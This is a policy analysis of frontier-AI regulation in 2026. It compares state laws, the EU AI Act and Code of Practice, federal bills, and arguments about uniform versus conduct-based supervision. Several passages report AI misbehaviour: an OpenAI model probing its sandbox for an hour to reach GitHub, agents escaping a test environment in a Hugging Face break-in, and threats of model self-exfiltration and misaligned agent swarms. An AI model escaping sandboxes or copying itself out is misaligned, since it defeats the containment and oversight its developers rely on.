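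Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the law as modelled substantially on the other two. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the main difference as a requirement that large developers undergo an independent audit every year. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin in January 2028.

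The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state Senate passed, spells out how an audit works:

- The developer hires the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
- The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may insist that the auditor reads them on its premises and takes no copies.
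- The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority.
- The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center says the three laws appear to be "an intentionally coordinated set", with California contributing transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audits. The shared wording supports this. A company that meets the strictest version of each duty will mostly comply with all three laws, so in practice a large developer faces one set of American rules enforced by three states. The centre also thinks the combination resembles the EU's AI Act. It does in outline, but the AI Act requires developers to take precautions, whereas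 the American laws mostly require them to describe and follow their own.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act places its heavier duties on models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models above 10^25 operations. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, that a company with such a model on the European market must meet the safety requirements unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, so unlike the American states, it could cover a future model like o1-mini.

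The heavier duties are short and general. A provider must evaluate its model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Code of Practice sets out procedures for meeting these duties. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and companies may sign all, some or none of them.

Under the safety chapter, a signatory must name the kinds of attacker it will protect its models from. The list must include non-state outside attackers and insiders, including a model trying to copy itself out of the company. The signatory must also bring in independent evaluators for a new model unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and the Code recommends giving them at least twenty business days of access. The deadline for a first incident report is two days for a serious disruption of critical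 infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act applies to all of them regardless, so xAI must still meet the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright, and Meta must meet all of the Act's requirements.

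Signing the Code changes how a developer proves compliance and how closely officials watch it. A signatory can point to the Code. A company that hasn't signed must demonstrate "alternative adequate means", for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's and explaining the gaps. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines under which such companies may also face more requests for information and for access to test their models, throughout each model's life. The reason given in the guidelines is that the AI Office will understand less about what these companies are doing.

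The Code can also affect a fine. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and take into account the provider's commitments under a code of practice. The article doesn't specify whether these commitments should raise or lower the fine. A company that signed in good faith and broke the rules once has a decent case for a smaller fine. That case is much weaker if the company ignored its commitments after signing, and the Commission could reasonably treat that failure as part of the gravity of the infringement.

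The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, so there is very little enforcement to assess yet. Reporting already looks like a weak point. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the duty to report incidents depends on one definition whose scope is legally uncertain. It notes that OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems and hasn't disclosed whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

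| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Any general-purpose model |
| Stricter tier | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Main duty in that tier | Publish and follow a safety framework | The same, in more detail, and file a disclosure statement | The same as California, with a disclosure statement and an audit | Evaluate models and mitigate systemic risks |
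| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators for most new models under the Code |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Enforcement since August 2026 |

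All three states shorten their deadline to 24 hours when an incident puts someone in imminent danger.

### Federal action without a statute

The existing federal rules come from the White House. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, appeared at the start of June 2026. A day later, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. According to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), the blueprint proposed "reverse federalism," in which Congress would codify recent and pending state laws.

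An executive order directs federal agencies. It can't set up a system of duties and fines for private companies unless Congress has already given the president that authority, so it is unlikely to sort developers into tiers. The administration has nevertheless gone further in practice than any statute, including by intervening against single models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a Senate bill requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that the White House's SI Force (Super Intelligence Force) has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the companies comply, American developers will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them.

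### The bills in Congress

The first serious attempt at a federal statute was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. It uses the same upper tier as the state laws, which covers companies with a frontier model and more than $500 million in revenue. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among these companies.

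The draft was stricter with these companies than any state law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that licensed independent auditors would have checked them every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems, and that fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day. In return, the draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed up to that point, but thought its sweeping limits on state law made it harmful on balance.

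Its sponsors then split up the draft because, as a single bill, it might have gone to eight House committees. They introduced the safety rules as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Saxena writes that this bill sets obligations based on what a system can do, with the lightest ones for companies that only use other people's AI tools. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes audits and assessments that depend on a company's revenue and resources. Both accounts can be right if the bill uses capability to determine who is covered and company size to determine how heavy the audit is.

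The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, including the model's internal use. The order could apply to a developer of any size if the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Trahan was rewriting the bill in November, and Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by the start of December. Lau and colleagues note that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement.

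Two rivals to FRONTIER appeared at about the same time. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November and a discussion draft soon after. (Senator Mark Warner has a different proposal with the same name.) Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get a licence for each advanced model before releasing it. Hashim and colleagues find the same structure in all three bills. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models, and the government could block the dangerous ones. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three, and none would override stronger state laws.

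Anthropic's private draft bill is narrower. The framework behind it, from June 2026, covers a company only if it trains very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The research test would close the gap in the state laws by fully covering a rich laboratory with no sales. If the draft keeps these tests, they would also greatly weaken David Sacks' objection to a threshold of 10^25 operations, because few startups would cross that threshold and also meet one of the other two tests.

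Baker Botts adds that outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would regularly review every covered developer. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it to the department. Only the department could ask the court for a halt, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

Some Democrats would rather regulate AI companies like banks, through a federal charter. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed such a framework. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* puts a bank-style charter at one end of the range of Democratic ideas and technical standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology at the other. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper, suggests sorting by a hazard scale. In safety engineering, a hazard usually means the harm something could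 do before anyone takes precautions. A scale based on that meaning would be a finer version of a capability trigger and would put equally capable models on the same step, whoever made them.

### After the midterm elections

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027, with 56 of 100 Senate seats and a margin of at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. That month, House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which had more than two dozen members by the start of December.

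The Democrats' majorities aren't large enough to pass a frontier law alone. They will be four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and much further from the two-thirds in each house needed to override a veto. The National Law Review expects many proposals to fail before the 2028 elections, and notes that the administration has opposed binding safety mandates. It gives bipartisan bills such as FRONTIER a better chance of getting past the filibuster. If Trahan goes ahead without Obernolte, she may lose that advantage.

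Congress now seems much less likely to override the state laws, so the two tiers of SB 53 will probably remain the American baseline for some time. Even if Congress can't legislate, it is likely to keep questioning developers. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report misalignment and safety incidents to them within 48 hours of detection. That deadline is shorter than any of the three states normally sets, though for now it is only a request.

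### Where A, B and C fall

The laws and bills differ little in which of the three imaginary developers from earlier sections they cover. A and B, with $40 billion in revenue each, are past every threshold, while C, the small open-weight developer, trained its model with 3 × 10^25 operations.

| Law or proposal | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Upper tier | Exempt |
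| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk tier | Systemic-risk tier, if it offers its model in Europe |
| Great American AI Act draft | Covered | Exempt |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Covered, with the heaviest audits | Depends on how the bill draws its capability line |
| Anthropic's framework of June 2026 | Covered | Exempt |

In Europe, C would currently face the same rules as A and B. It could avoid the rules for models with systemic risk by training its next model with less than 10^25 operations, unless the Commission designated the model anyway. The Act exempts open models from some paperwork, but not if they have systemic risk. Because 3 per cent of C's turnover is less than €15 million, its maximum fine would be €15 million, which is more than a quarter of its annual turnover.

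No frontier law in the United States applies to C. California's legislators knew about this gap. They wrote that smaller companies may pose a risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

### Which provisions distinguish A from B?

A and B are in the same tier under every law, so any difference in their treatment has to come from how each law responds to what they do.

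B takes sixty days to report an incident, which would miss the deadline in all three states if the incident is one that must be reported. New York and Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so ten late reports would cost B at most $28 million in either state, or 0.07 per cent of a year's revenue. The higher maximum for later violations is the only provision in the three statutes that treats a developer differently because of its record.

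Many of B's incidents wouldn't qualify under the states' narrow shared definition. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. The only other incidents that count are actual catastrophes and cases where a model deceives its own developer to get around its controls, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, if it injured nobody, would count only if the model had deceived its developer in this way. B could therefore stay silent about a long series of lesser accidents without missing any deadline. The European Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and serious damage to property, so B's slowness would violate it more often.

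B also ships its models before it has finished testing them. The state laws don't forbid this. They require B to follow its own safety framework, so whether B has broken the law depends on what B promised. If A's framework commits it to finish every test two weeks before release, and A once finishes a test three days late, A has violated SB 53. But if B's framework promises only to test "as appropriate", B may release a half-tested model without breaking the law.

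On this point the laws can disadvantage the more careful company, and they give every developer a reason to promise less. Publicity limits the problem somewhat, because customers and journalists can compare the framework on B's website with A's. B must also justify any material change to its framework, and it can be fined if it falsely claims to have finished its tests. But none of the three statutes sets a minimum standard for a framework's quality.

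The main complaint of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, is that no existing or proposed law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This is a fair reading of the American statutes, but it is too strong for Europe. There, the Act itself requires providers to evaluate their models and mitigate systemic risks, so B can't lower its obligations by writing a vaguer document. The claim about proposals is also out of date, because three bills would now let the government block a dangerous model regardless of its developer's framework.

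From 2028, the Illinois audits will make the difference between A and B visible. An auditor would have to describe B's material deviations from the law's requirements and give an opinion on its internal controls, and B would have to publish most of this. But the auditor checks compliance, so a developer with an undemanding framework could still get a clean report. The audit schedule is also the same whatever the results, so A can't skip a year after several good audits and B doesn't face an extra audit after a bad one.

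European law leaves more room for judgment. The Commission could fine B up to about $1.2 billion, 1,200 times California's maximum, and must adjust the amount to the gravity and duration of what B did and to the commitments B has made. Companies that haven't signed the Code also get extra scrutiny. This is the clearest case in force of supervision that varies with a company's behaviour, but it depends only on whether the company has signed. A and B start with the same scrutiny if both have signed, but if A had declined, even on principle, it could expect more questions than B.

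Some of the federal proposals would separate A and B more sharply. A daily fine like the one in the Great American AI Act draft grows with the delay, so B could be fined $45 million for a report 45 days overdue, where SB 53 allows $1 million. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would depend on whether a developer's activity, including its precautions, is dangerous, so B could receive an order when A, with an equally capable model, did not. But officials could issue an order only if a catastrophe were imminent, and ordinary carelessness like B's would rarely meet that condition. They would have a small penalty for B's habits and a drastic one for an emergency, with little in between. A licence or charter with conditions attached could provide an intermediate option, depending on what the regulator is allowed to consider.

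Liability would treat developers A and B from the earlier invented example differently without requiring an official to judge their conduct. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. If courts awarded the same damages for each death, B's expected damages would be five times A's. This assumes that victims can prove which model harmed them and that the company can pay the damages after a catastrophe.

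Apart from California's newer laws on auditors and safe harbours, New York offers the best existing opening for closer supervision of B. The state's new office can add reporting requirements, and this power expressly covers information about what follows a critical safety incident. The office could therefore write a rule requiring more detailed reports from developers that have had such an incident.

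## What speaks for holding every frontier developer to the same rule?

Supporters of a uniform rule argue that the danger comes from a model's capability, that uneven rules reward the developers who escape them, and that courts can apply a single standard more easily. They also expect companies to game any rule that offers lighter treatment, and they think a developer's good record is a poor guide to the safety of its next model. They would object even if New York's office took the small step of demanding fuller reports from developers that have had a serious incident.

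Much of the support for a common rule comes from the heads of three leading developers. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares their 2026 proposals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, like the one for aviation, that could block a model's release from the agency's first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, modeled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. All three want outside tests for a small class of frontier models.

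These proposals deal mainly with duties. Some arguments for a uniform rule justify the same duties for every developer but not the same scrutiny.

### Danger comes from the capability

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national rules, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that he wanted them based on what models can do, not on company size. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would have his proposed standards body identify frontier models by their benchmark scores, regardless of country of origin or whether they are open or closed. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would send every model above a compute threshold to a qualified third party, which would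 test it for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

The simplest argument for holding every developer to the same rule is that models can be stolen. If a spy copies a developer's model, most of the developer's precautions no longer apply, because its monitoring runs on its own servers and the thief can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. After the theft, it hardly matters whether the model came from a careful developer or a careless one.

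In the invented example from the first section, A's precautions held expected deaths to one a year and B's held them to five. Suppose each company also has a 0.5 per cent chance per year that someone steals its model and uses it to kill 1,000 people. This adds five expected deaths a year to each company's total, making six for A and ten for B. B is still more dangerous, but less than twice as dangerous as A instead of five times.

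The calculation assumes that A's model is as easy to steal as B's, but a careful company would try to make its model harder to steal. Amodei (2026), who wants common rules, gives the best reply to the argument from equal danger in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". The risk of criminal misuse depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. The risk of losing control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents escaped from the company's own test environment without anyone stealing a model, so containment mattered as well as capability.

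Amodei still concludes that everyone needs the same basic obligations. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, but less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. OpenAI applies the argument less consistently. According to NDTV, it doesn't want a national framework to restrict open models. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can strip out its safeguards, so with these models, capability comes closest to determining the danger by itself.

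Equal capability is therefore a good reason to test A's and B's models for the same dangers and to require the same minimum security from both. It isn't a good reason to inspect A and B equally often, because inspectors visit to check precautions, and the likelihood of harm depends on those precautions.

### Uneven rules reward whoever escapes them

According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis has described AI developers as working in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worries about a race to the bottom. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies acknowledged in a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that no company can realistically slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better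 by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to test a new model fully or to rush it out. A company that rushes while its rival tests takes many of the rival's customers. If both rush, neither gets ahead, and accidents and lost trust cost them both money. The figures below are invented annual profits in billions of dollars.

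| No common duty | B tests fully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 14 |
| **A rushes** | A 14, B 4 | A 7, B 7 |

If B tests, A earns 14 by rushing and 10 by testing. If B rushes, A earns 7 by rushing and 4 by testing. A therefore rushes either way, and so does B for the same reasons. They each earn 7, when they would have earned 10 each if both had tested.

Now suppose the law requires both companies to test fully, and the expected penalty for rushing is $5 billion, after accounting for the chance of escaping punishment.

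| Common duty to test | B tests fully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 9 |
| **A rushes** | A 9, B 4 | A 2, B 2 |

Testing is now the better choice for each company whatever the other does, so both test and earn 10. A law that put the duty on A alone would give A its worst result, because A would test while B rushed and earned 14, twice what B earns with no law. This is the case for binding everyone. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, which attacks Amodei's plan, quotes him as saying that regulation should target all American frontier companies because it then covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how developers could stop work together after a dangerous test result, describes four schemes, ranging from pauses that rely on public pressure to a legal requirement to test and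 to pause if a dangerous capability turns up. Only the legal requirement would bind a company that refused to join.

But the same duty will deter both companies only if the expected penalty exceeds $4 billion, the most that either can gain by rushing. In this example, New York's maximum penalty of $3 million for a repeat violation is more than a thousand times too small. The European Commission could fine B $1.2 billion, which is still too little. The power to block a release might be enough, since a company can lose far more from a model it can't sell than from a fine.

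Amodei's account of his strategy gives some reason to doubt the first table. He thinks companies also compete to look responsible, which he calls a "race to the top". He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. If a reputation for care were worth more than $4 billion a year to each company in the example, both would test without any law. Companies do sometimes slow down voluntarily. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Altman argued in September that companies shouldn't wait for legislation before adopting new safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*.

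Competition can outweigh a developer's concern for its reputation. Anthropic wants to be known for caution, but Dawn reports that in February 2026 it withdrew a promise to hold back potentially dangerous AI and said it would no longer do so if rivals were close to matching its capabilities.

Some critics accept that the race exists but distrust the people who propose to end it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that unregulated competition leads to a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning that race and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. The American Conservative calls the likely result a cartel. Apart from the burden on newcomers, a slowdown that affects every company equally would tend to preserve the current ranking, so the leader has a reason to favor it. This is a reason to keep the companies from writing the rule, but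 it doesn't show that any of them should be exempt.

The table also gives a reason against an American rule that leaves Chinese developers free to rush. Hassabis proposes eventually requiring every frontier model to pass the tests before its developer can offer it in the United States. This would close part of the gap, but a foreign developer could still publish its model's weights for anyone to download. Kahn points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labelling and on marking AI-generated content, but such rules don't slow work on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic argued in June that a credible slowdown would need several well-funded companies in several countries to stop on the same terms and verify that the others had stopped, according to Quartz (2026).

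All of this is compatible with supervising B more closely than A. The argument from competition is an argument against exempting any developer from the duty to test. Inspecting B more closely raises the expected penalty for rushing, which is also how the common duty discourages it.

### Certainty for companies and courts

If a statute requires every covered developer to report within 72 hours, a company knows what to do and a court can decide whether it complied. If the requirement also depends on whether the company has behaved "responsibly", the company has to guess how an official will judge it, and can challenge that judgment in court. Altman has asked for consistent federal requirements, and Amodei wants any power to block models to come with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

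Events in the summer of 2026 gave them reason to worry. Administration officials intervened over particular models twice, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Axios describes both interventions as improvised. In its commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology adds that predictability lets companies plan for the rules instead of only reacting to them. It wants a regulator to follow the Administrative Procedure Act when revising binding requirements, which would mean publishing proposed rules, taking comments and giving reasons, as the Act requires of US agencies.

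The commentary also shows that a uniform rule can be just as unclear as a differentiated one. OpenAI's blueprint would apply its duties to frontier developers generally, but several of those duties depend on the term "severe risk", which it never defines. Congress also treated all companies alike in its 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, but four years later the government still hadn't settled which incidents they must report.

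A rule based on a company's conduct can be precise. New York's higher maximum fine for a second violation depends on a company's record, and its meaning is clear. A rule that sent an extra auditor to any developer with two late reports in three years would be equally clear. Companies and courts need a criterion that officials publish beforehand and can prove with documents. That need is a strong objection to letting officials favour "responsible" developers at their discretion, but a very weak one to a short list of factual triggers for closer inspection.

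### Lobbying and box-ticking

If good behaviour earns lighter treatment, companies have a reason to influence what counts as good behaviour and to produce whatever the regulator can measure. A company can run many easy tests if the regulator counts tests, or admit auditors for weeks and show them little if it counts days of access.

The largest developers are well placed to do this because regulators need their help. Hassabis proposes that his standards body first develop its tests in consultation with the frontier developers. Later it would write its own "held-out" tests, which developers would not see in advance, to keep them from tuning their models to a known test without making them safer in general. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a federal evaluator would also develop its methods with the companies it evaluates. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a body that keeps updating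 its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with. The institute thinks the government could instead acquire the staff and methods to evaluate models by itself, though this would take longer.

A regulator that depends on the industry's money may never use a stricter category for risky firms. FINRA, Hassabis' model for the standards body, can label a high-risk brokerage "restricted" to warn off investors, which amounts to harsher treatment for a bad history. But Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites the consultancy SLCG, which found that FINRA hadn't applied the label to any firm in the first year after it got the power. From public data on complaints, regulatory events and links to expelled firms, SLCG identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it may be inclined to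 find culprits, and one year is a short trial. Still, the precedent matters because the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA in July 2026, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

But uniform rules don't prevent capture either. Kahn also cites Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, who says the ordinary fines that apply to every brokerage are so low that some large ones find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Similarly, if all frontier developers have to pass the same test, they all benefit when the test is easy, and none has a reason to object. When treatment depends on conduct, a developer at least wants the regulator to notice a rival's failings.

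A regulator that grades five companies every year makes five decisions that companies can lobby over, while a uniform rule requires only one. This seems a stronger argument against conduct-based treatment than the one from legal certainty, because careful drafting can make a criterion clear but can't remove the incentive to game it. Giving the regulator independent funding and staff would help, as would the independent audits that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for. But hiring an outside evaluator doesn't guarantee independence. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic will pay Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which gives Accenture an obvious reason to keep Anthropic happy.

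### A good record and the next model

A developer's record comes from its existing models, while regulation is needed most for the next one. In 2026 OpenAI found that an unreleased model for long tasks could get around guardrails in ways that the company's existing evaluations hadn't captured. Kahn describes one case in which the model was told to post a result on GitHub, a site for sharing code, while running in a sandbox, a closed environment without wider internet access. It spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox and used them to reach the site. OpenAI paused deployment and built new safeguards. A regulator who saw only good results on the older tests would have had no warning of this behavior.

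Developers' safety frameworks have the same weakness. According to NDTV Profit, Altman says earlier frameworks focused mainly on deploying finished models, and faster progress now requires tools for making development itself safe. OpenAI therefore writes a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to increase capability significantly. A company could have followed its old framework perfectly and still have had no practice at writing a safety case before training.

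The potential harm can also grow while a company's conduct stays the same. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was describing agents about as misaligned as the swarm that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable. If he is even partly right, a few harmless incidents with this year's models are weak evidence that next year's incidents will be harmless too.

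No study has yet tested how well a frontier developer's record predicts its safety with a more capable model. Arithmetic suggests that a clean record wouldn't prove much. Suppose a careful company has a 2 per cent chance of a serious incident each year, a careless one has a 10 per cent chance, and a regulator initially thinks a company is equally likely to be either. After three years without an incident, the probability that the company is careful rises only from 50 to 56 per cent, because even careless companies usually go three years without one. If the company has had at least one incident in that time, the probability that it is careless is 82 per cent. This calculation assumes that a company's yearly risk stays the same from one model to the next.

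The reply is that a developer's record also includes late reports, unfinished tests and obstructed auditors. These happen more often than serious incidents, so they give a regulator more to work with, and they reflect the company's habits more than the properties of one model. Whether those habits persist is an empirical question. Prediction is also difficult under a uniform rule, since OpenAI's older tests would still have missed the sandbox problem if the law had required every developer to use them. New capabilities are a reason to update the common tests, and to let credit for good behaviour expire when a developer trains a much more capable model.

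### If duties are common and only supervision varies

Regulators could hold every frontier developer to the same minimum requirements for testing, security and incident reporting, and vary only how often and how closely officials check. This would mostly address the argument from equal danger, because a dangerous capability would trigger the same precautions at A and at B. Officials would still need to inspect A enough to confirm that its model is hard to steal.

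Competition still limits how lightly officials can treat A. In the second payoff table, testing was the better choice as long as the expected penalty for rushing was more than $4 billion. If the penalty is $10 billion, and inspectors have a 45 per cent chance of catching A and an 80 per cent chance of catching B, the expected penalties are $4.5 billion and $8 billion, and both companies still test. But if officials inspect A so lightly because of its good record that its chance of getting caught falls to 30 per cent, its expected penalty is only $3 billion. A then earns $11 billion by rushing and $10 billion by testing, so it rushes, while B, under closer watch, keeps testing and earns $4 billion.

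Legal certainty is no longer much of an obstacle if officials publish the grounds for extra inspections in advance, but gaming still is. Companies would lobby over who gets inspected instead of for lighter duties, and box-ticking would work as well as before on inspectors who check only for formal compliance.

Poor prediction is a strong objection to a large reduction in supervision for A but a weak objection to extra visits for B, because regulators learn more from an incident than from the absence of one. Poor prediction also supports a minimum level of supervision for every developer, whatever its record. Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to every frontier developer would provide that minimum. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether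 a company follows the practices it claims. They would also be there when the next model began training. Officials could then send more inspectors to B without withdrawing the evaluators from A.

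## Do frontier developers behave differently enough for the law to take notice?

Sending more inspectors to B than to A makes sense only if real developers differ as these two invented ones do. Outside groups have graded real developers and tracked their promises, and the incidents and government tests of 2026 provide more evidence. Together, these sources distinguish the best developers from the worst quite clearly, but they distinguish the leaders from one another much less clearly.

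### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on how responsibly they develop and release AI. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. The summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

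Many of the indicators describe conduct, such as whether independent experts can test a model before its release. Some describe the model itself, including its scores on safety benchmarks. Two come closer to describing opinions: whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. A developer could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute, although these are only two of the 37 indicators.

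Seven experts did the grading, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Each expert graded the domains closest to their own field, using letter grades worth from 4.3 points for an A+ down to 0 for an F. The indicators within a domain had no fixed weights, so each grader decided which ones mattered most. The institute averaged the grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains, so the four indicators on existential safety together count for as much as the ten on information sharing.

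The table compares the summer scores with those of the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that winter.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Summer grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | D+ |
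| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | F |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 | – | F |

The gap between the top and the bottom reflects differences in what companies do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all document their tests for dangerous capabilities, work with outside testers and pay people who find flaws. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have no published safety framework. xAI has one, but the institute found no procedure in it linking a crossed danger threshold to a release decision.

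The leaders are much harder to tell apart. All three got a C+ in risk assessment, the domain most relevant to whether a developer finishes its tests. They also share some large omissions. None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people to cause harm, on its flagship model. Almost none obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

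The top three kept their order between the two editions, but the order below them changed considerably. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. In the winter edition, however, the five companies below the top three were only 0.19 points apart, so small changes could easily reorder them. The institute had also changed the assessment slightly by adding a panel member and two indicators, one on how companies handle major incidents and one on military use. A fall of 0.03 points lowered OpenAI's overall grade from C+ to C. If a legal consequence had depended on the letter grade, OpenAI would have faced it over a difference that is probably meaningless.

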